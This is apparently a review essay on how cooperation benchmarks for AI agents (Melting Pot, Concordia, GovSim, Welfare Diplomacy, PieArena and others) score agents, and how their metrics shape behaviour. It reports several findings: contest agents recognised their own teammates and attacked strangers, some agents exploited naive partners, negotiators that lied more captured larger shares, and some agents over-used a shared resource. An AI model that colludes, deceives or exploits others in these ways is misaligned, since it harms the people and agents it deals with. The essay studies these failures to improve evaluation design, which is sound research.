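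Varied scenarios would do much less against recognition signals. A fixed opening sequence separates teammates from any stranger that does not use it, however that stranger behaves, even if the entrants have never seen its behavior before. A contest could defeat the signal by having background players copy the sequence or by filling some focal seats with other teams' agents. Ranking by game would not remove the incentive to attack strangers, since doing so can raise a team's score within Territory alone. It would only limit how far a team could rise through such attacks in one game.

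I think the metric, focal return, explains most of what happened. Teams using quite different methods saw an advantage in favouring their own agents over strangers, and doing so raised their scores.

Collective return cannot be used for the whole suite because some of its games are zero-sum. This contest included none of those games, so the organizers could have used collective return, but it would have produced a tie in the Territory example. If the focal and background returns had been added with equal weight, peace would have scored higher in that example, by 2 to 1.125.

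Such a score also rewards agents for letting aggressors and free riders prosper, even though the Cooperative AI Foundation had listed punishing defectors in its announcement as one of the cooperative behaviours it hoped to see. Trivedi and colleagues proposed the more modest change of reporting the background return as a secondary measure, as Leibo and colleagues had suggested in 2021. If organizers only report this return, however, entrants competing for a prize still have no reason to raise it.

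Many of the same organizers later ran a successor contest with agents built on language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) keeps the premise that a test of cooperation should put agents among unfamiliar partners.

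## Metrics in benchmarks for language-model agents

Entrants in the successor contest wrote prompts and software to run around a language model that Google had already trained, and the agents did not learn from their scores. Most tests of language-model agents work this way, so there is no training reward for the metric to differ from. The metric still affects how agents behave, because people compare models, prompts and software by their scores and keep whichever does best.

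This selection can favour much the same conduct as training would. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a competition between negotiating prompts. GPT-4.5 rated each prompt for warmth and dominance, and the researchers compared these ratings with the value each agent claimed, the value both sides created, and the counterpart's satisfaction. Dominant prompts mainly helped agents claim more value within agreements and had no significant effect on value created or counterpart satisfaction. A developer who chose prompts by value claimed would therefore tend to select dominant ones.

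### The Concordia contest

The contest ran in late 2024 on Concordia, a text-based simulation platform. Each agent describes its intended action in ordinary language, and a "game master", also built on a language model, decides what happens and tells the players. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues report the results in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. Every entry ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and the rules limited how often an agent could call it. The teams therefore competed on the software around the model, such as the agent's memory, its calculations and the questions it asked the model before acting.

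The contest had five substrates:

| Substrate | Situation |
|---|---|
| Reality Show | Contestants talk, then play Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or Stag Hunt |
| Pub Coordination | Friends with different favourite pubs try to meet in the same one, and a pub may be unexpectedly closed |
| Haggling | Two to four fruit merchants bargain over prices |
| Labor Collective Action | Workers choose between striking for higher wages and earning a day's pay |
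| State Formation | The elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and need their own villagers' support |

As in Melting Pot, scenarios came in resident and visitor modes. The organizers based the background characters on common patterns of human behavior, such as naive altruism, stubbornness and conditional cooperation. They gave each copy of an entrant's agent its own life history and personality, so teams could not tailor an agent to one role. The final evaluation used 14 held-out scenarios with different times, places and group sizes, and some had uncooperative background characters.

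The paper describes the score in two ways. In its description of the protocol, the score depends on the proportion of all players who follow jointly cooperative strategies. In its appendix, a language model assigns each agent a number based on how events turned out, and the score comes from individual returns. The two accounts would agree if a focal agent did well exactly when it took its opportunities for mutual gain, as Smith and colleagues intended.

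The "only if" part is doubtful, as it was in the 2023 contest. Unless reputation or retaliation makes defection less profitable than cooperation, a visitor can earn more by defecting against naive altruists, as in the public goods example, even though this lowers the proportion of cooperators. The paper mentions that the test scenarios contained multiple opportunities to exploit irrational behaviour.

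Background returns would have shown how often agents took those opportunities, but the results include only focal scores, with none for the background characters or the whole group. Smith and colleagues write that defection typically lowered both social welfare and the agent's own performance, but they don't report the welfare results. They also had a language model rate the agents' logs for ten traits, including fairness, empathy and aggressiveness, but these ratings don't measure the returns of an agent's partners.

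The paper doesn't list lessons from 2023, but several design choices address problems seen that year. The organizers rescaled scores between each scenario's theoretical minimum and maximum, so weak baselines could no longer produce scores far above 1. Their main ranking used Elo ratings, which ignore margins, so a huge lead in one game could not by itself give an entry a high rank. Free text also makes it harder to write a fixed program like the 2023 winner's. But the organizers did not adopt the proposal to report background returns alongside focal returns.

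Some teams still tried to recognize their own agents. Sherlock looked for likely colluders and switched strategies between resident and visitor modes, while Secret AIgent tried to detect clones and cooperate with them. They came 23rd and 20th out of 26 in the first evaluation round, so recognition did not bring the success it had in 2023. The incentive to recognize one's own agents remained, and a stronger model might have made better use of it.

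### Low scores and an unstable order

The average score was 0.426 on the scale from 0 to 1. Agents approached 0.9 on average in one scenario but did poorly in most. Only five entries did significantly better than the organizers' baseline, a "rational agent". These figures come from one small model, which sometimes failed to produce relevant text, so they are weak evidence of what larger models can do.

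After the first round, the five highest-rated entries and the baseline went on to a final in which they played one another:

| Finalist | First-round Elo (rank) | Final Elo |
|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 (4th) | 1561 |
| fluffyagent | 1577 (2nd) | 1538 |
| Loss-aversion agent | 1562 (5th) | 1533 |
| super_agent | 1566 (3rd) | 1476 |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 1477 (16th) | 1459 |
| MegaMind | 1588 (1st) | 1433 |

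MegaMind went from first to last. Its first-round lead over the fourth-placed entry was only 24 points, which corresponds to winning about 53 per cent of the time. But its partners had also changed, and it chose among several "expert" personalities based on whom it faced, so its results may have depended heavily on its opponents.

Smith and colleagues also ranked the entries by voting rules that treat each scenario or match as a ballot. The eventual winner's first-round position ranged from second to 13th, depending on the rule. In the final, the Elo ratings and all three voting rules produced the same top three. The winning agent was designed to find common ground with others while still accounting for its own expected profit, which fits the idea of cooperation as skill in pursuing one's own goals.

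The organizers had labelled each scenario in advance with the abilities they expected it to require. Agents' expected scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower on scenarios labelled as requiring persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Smith and colleagues take this as evidence that the benchmark tests cooperation, but scores would also be lower if these labels simply marked harder scenarios. Several teams reported much higher scores in development than in the final evaluation, so overfitting to familiar scenarios remained a problem.

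### GovSim

GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation) was designed to score the group. Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced it in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) to test whether language models can share a renewable resource, such as a fishery. In the version that *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes, five copies of one model each privately choose how much to harvest, then discuss the situation. They repeat this each month until the resource collapses or 12 months have passed.

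The benchmark reports how long the resource survives and the share of runs in which it lasts to the end. It also reports total gain, harvest efficiency, equality between agents, and over-usage, which is how often agents take more than the resource can replace.

A simple example shows why the benchmark needs several measures. Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever the agents leave doubles by the next month, up to 100 tonnes. Five agents can then take a total of 50 tonnes a month without shrinking the stock.

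| What the agents take | Months of fishing | Total catch | Equality index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tonnes each, every month | 12 | 600 | 1 |
| 5 tonnes each, every month | 12 | 300 | 1 |
| 50 tonnes for one agent, nothing for the rest | 12 | 600 | 0.2 |
| 20 tonnes each in the first month | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 tonnes each, then 20 each in the last month | 12 | 650 | 1 |

Survival time reveals a problem only in the fourth group. It does not reflect the second group's excessive caution or the inequality in the third. The last group ranks first by total catch, although it empties the lake, because nothing after the twelfth month counts.

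Researchers who want a single number have to weight these measures. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) runs GovSim with newer models, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3-32B, and uses a combined score that emphasizes survival and low over-usage. In the example, such a score would be nearly the same for the first two groups, although one catches twice as much as the other.

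In the original experiments, no model sustained the resource in more than 54 per cent of runs. Without discussion, agents overused the resource by 22 per cent. These results are for models from 2024 and don't show what current models can do. An extension, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), lets five agents propose and vote on rules that the program then enforces. When fish were abundant, self-governance raised the rate of whole-community survival by 22.5 percentage points. The advantage disappeared when the lake could no longer feed all five agents.

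The choice of group measure matters under that scarcity because a community without savings must reduce what its members need or let someone starve. A measure of whether all five survive gives the same result whether one agent dies or four do, so it can't reward a group for limiting its losses. Counting survivors would reward this, but it would also give a good score to a group that always sacrificed the same weak member to save the other four.

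### Welfare Diplomacy

The agents in a GovSim team usually all use the same model, so the scores don't show what happens when a greedy agent from outside the team joins. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) measures this separately. It changes the board game Diplomacy, in which seven countries compete for territory, so that players can also gain by disbanding their armies and investing in their people's welfare. Peace can then benefit everyone, but a country without an army is easy to attack.

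The first score is the Nash welfare of the seven players when one model plays all of them, so a model scores well by cooperating with itself. The second score is exploitability, which is measured by giving one or two of the seats to agents built to take advantage of the other players. It is close to the gain from deviating, $G_i$, but also covers pairs of players who deviate together.

Larger models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, tended to reach higher Nash welfare than smaller ones. Many agents did no better than random play, and none of the cooperative groups effectively deterred exploiters. The models are three years old, so these results are now mainly of historical interest. Measuring both Nash welfare and exploitability is still useful, because a group that disarms completely can have excellent Nash welfare in self-play and be easy to exploit.

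Neither score measures how well a model does as a visitor among unfamiliar agents. The second test measures only how much a purpose-built exploiter can gain. A model that exploited weak neighbours could still do well on both measures if it avoided conflict with its own copies and defended itself.

### Joint gain and each side's share

Negotiation benchmarks can report group and individual outcomes for the same deal. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, tested 13 models on cases adapted from business-school courses. Each side has a private fallback, the payoff it gets if talks fail, and its surplus $s_i$ is whatever a deal gives it beyond that. The joint gain and side $i$'s share are

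$$P = s_1 + s_2, \qquad p_i = \frac{s_i}{P}.$$

An agent's own gain is therefore $p_iP$, and it can raise this by taking a larger share or by making the total larger.

Zhu and colleagues measured joint gain by having two copies of a model negotiate a job offer, and expressed it as a fraction of the highest possible total. They measured competitive skill by pairing different models in other cases. A model's skill rating reflects its share of the joint gain, adjusted for role and speaking order. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rating is fixed at zero. The table gives results for five of the models without extra planning software, with ranks out of 13 in brackets.

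| Model | Joint gain with a copy | Skill, several issues | Skill, price only | Deals reached with other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.960 (1) | 0.016 (4) | 0.460 (1) | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.953 (2) | −0.034 (7) | −0.004 (7) | 95.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.842 (7) | 0.147 (2) | 0.126 (2) | 96.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 (11) | 0.179 (1) | −0.318 (11) | 93.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 (13) | 0 (5) | 0 (6) | 84.3% |

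GPT-5 led on joint gain and, with all the competitive cases pooled, also had the highest skill rating. But in the cases with several issues, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest skill rating and came 11th on joint gain. Its lead in skill is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap, but its joint gain was below GPT-5's by well over the margin of error. The human pairs, all business students, averaged 0.874.

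The skill ratings imply that Claude Opus 4.5 would take about 54 per cent of the joint gain when negotiating with GPT-5 in a balanced case. If the total is 0.80, that share is worth 0.43, which is less than the 0.48 from half of 0.96. An agent can therefore take a larger share and still receive a lower payoff if it creates less value. This comparison is only an illustration, because the two scores come from different cases and the total depends on both negotiators.

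Across all 13 models, the rank correlation between joint gain and skill in cases with several issues was about 0.17 (1 means identical order). When Zhu and colleagues added software that tracked the other side's preferences and planned each round, the correlation rose to about 0.8. Grok 3 then ranked first on skill and second on joint gain, and GPT-5 the reverse. So the two abilities don't have to conflict, and a weak correlation in one setup may reflect the surrounding software as much as the models.

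Selecting agents by their share can also favour dishonest ones. In deals where both sides gained, agents that lied more than their opponents tended to take a larger share, while those with better reputations tended to take less. Both effects were small, about 2 percentage points for a typical difference in lying or reputation. Language models judged both traits.

### Delay, bad deals and failed talks

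A second study, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), found one model ahead on both measures, at least when delay carried no penalty. Nine models bargained over a supply contract in which only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. The two sides had ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment, and both got nothing if they failed. The models reached agreement in 98.9 per cent of the main self-play negotiations and captured 95.4 per cent of the best possible joint surplus.

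Self-play cannot show which model earns the most, because the buyer's and seller's shares always average 50 per cent. Liang and Xu also paired the three companies' flagship models with one another, with each model playing both buyer and seller. The table gives each model's average share over those pairings.

| Model | Joint surplus in self-play | Joint surplus after delay costs | Share as buyer | Share as seller | Average share |
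|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.8% | about 68% | 66.7% | 47.9% | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.2% | 76.9% | 54.7% | 43.3% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 98.7% | 50.8% | 60.2% | 27.3% | 43.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro had the highest share and the highest joint surplus. But if each extra round makes a deal worth less, GPT-5.2 has the highest joint surplus because it settles faster. (Gemini's figure after delay costs follows from the average for the three models.) The model with the highest individual payoff then no longer has the highest joint surplus, even though no agent has changed its behaviour.

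Joint surplus also does not show whether a deal harms one party. The weakest model from each company accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, while the flagships never did. Such deals accounted for only 0.56 of the 4.56 percentage points by which the models as a group fell short of the best possible surplus. Like any total, joint surplus is unaffected by transfers between the players, but a party's loss shows directly in its own payoff.

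A stronger model can also earn more without increasing the joint surplus. GPT-5.2 made an average of $931 when selling to the weaker GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini made $680 when selling to GPT-5.2. Mixed pairs created about as much joint surplus as matched ones, so the stronger model's advantage came largely from taking a larger share.

An individual score should also count failed negotiations. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) does this by dividing the tested agent's surplus by the amount available and giving it zero when talks fail. The score is therefore the agreement rate multiplied by the average share in completed deals. An agent that always agrees and takes 55 per cent scores 0.55, and one that takes 60 per cent but loses one deal in 25 scores 0.576. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), the agents that captured the most per deal were also the ones that occasionally held out until talks collapsed. Every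 model settled at least 96 per cent of its honest sessions, so failed talks cost the models little. A supplier that needed the sale could lose far more, but the agent's individual score would not include that loss.

### Familiar games and the effect of wording

A language model's training text almost certainly includes many of the textbooks and papers that have described the Prisoner's Dilemma and tit-for-tat for decades. If the model cooperates in a game it recognizes, it may be repeating the standard answer without having worked out which action has the best payoff in this case or given any weight to its partner's welfare. A researcher could test for this by keeping the familiar story but changing the payoffs so that the standard answer is wrong, and by putting the original payoffs in an unfamiliar story.

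Models can play a game poorly even when its solution has been published. Economists published the solution to the supply-contract game in 2015, yet the models in Liang and Xu's experiments took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the solution. They also divided the surplus more evenly than the solution predicts. When the seller was much more patient, buyers got 40 per cent of the surplus instead of about 13, and when the buyer was much more patient, they got 71 instead of about 91. Fairness norms in the training text or simple rules of thumb for bargaining could explain this.

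Wording can change the result even when the payoffs stay the same. When Liang and Xu removed free-text messages and allowed only numerical offers, GPT-5-mini's share as a buyer in self-play rose from 41.9 to 51.3 per cent. The same change shifted results in the sellers' favour for two of the Gemini models. In GovSim, prompting agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did made the resource last four months longer, in a simulation that runs for at most twelve months. The researchers only asked the agents to imagine this, whereas Melting Pot's universalization test puts it into practice.

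Incentives mattered more than wording in the supply-contract game. In negotiations between the two GPT models, changing how patient each side was supposed to be moved the buyer's share by about 40 percentage points, roughly four times the effect of removing messages. However, the prompt specified patience as a number. An agent that never trains on the game's reward receives both incentives and advice as text, so changing the payoffs also changes the wording. A score therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt and set of software, and may not hold for the same model with another prompt.

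Other parts of the test can also change the score. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) cites a reproduction of an earlier negotiation benchmark in which the results depended on the choice of model and on how the researchers configured the framework. Language models also often do the measuring. They assign the scores in Concordia and extract the final contract from the conversation in the supply-chain study. Liang and Xu checked 300 of those extractions with a model from another company and found almost complete agreement. Contract terms are easy to check this way, but two models could agree that an agent was "fair" because they share a bias.

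Using the same model for every player creates further problems. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn that agents built on similar models can all fail on the same input, which they call monoculture collapse. Copies can also agree easily because they use the same phrases and assumptions, which would raise a group's score in GovSim or Welfare Diplomacy without making the model any better at cooperating with unfamiliar partners. Reid and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of evidence, such as simulations, data from real use and deliberate attempts to break the system. For a claim about cooperation, this would mean testing a model with copies of itself, with other models and with exploiters, using several wordings of the same payoffs, and recording what every player receives.
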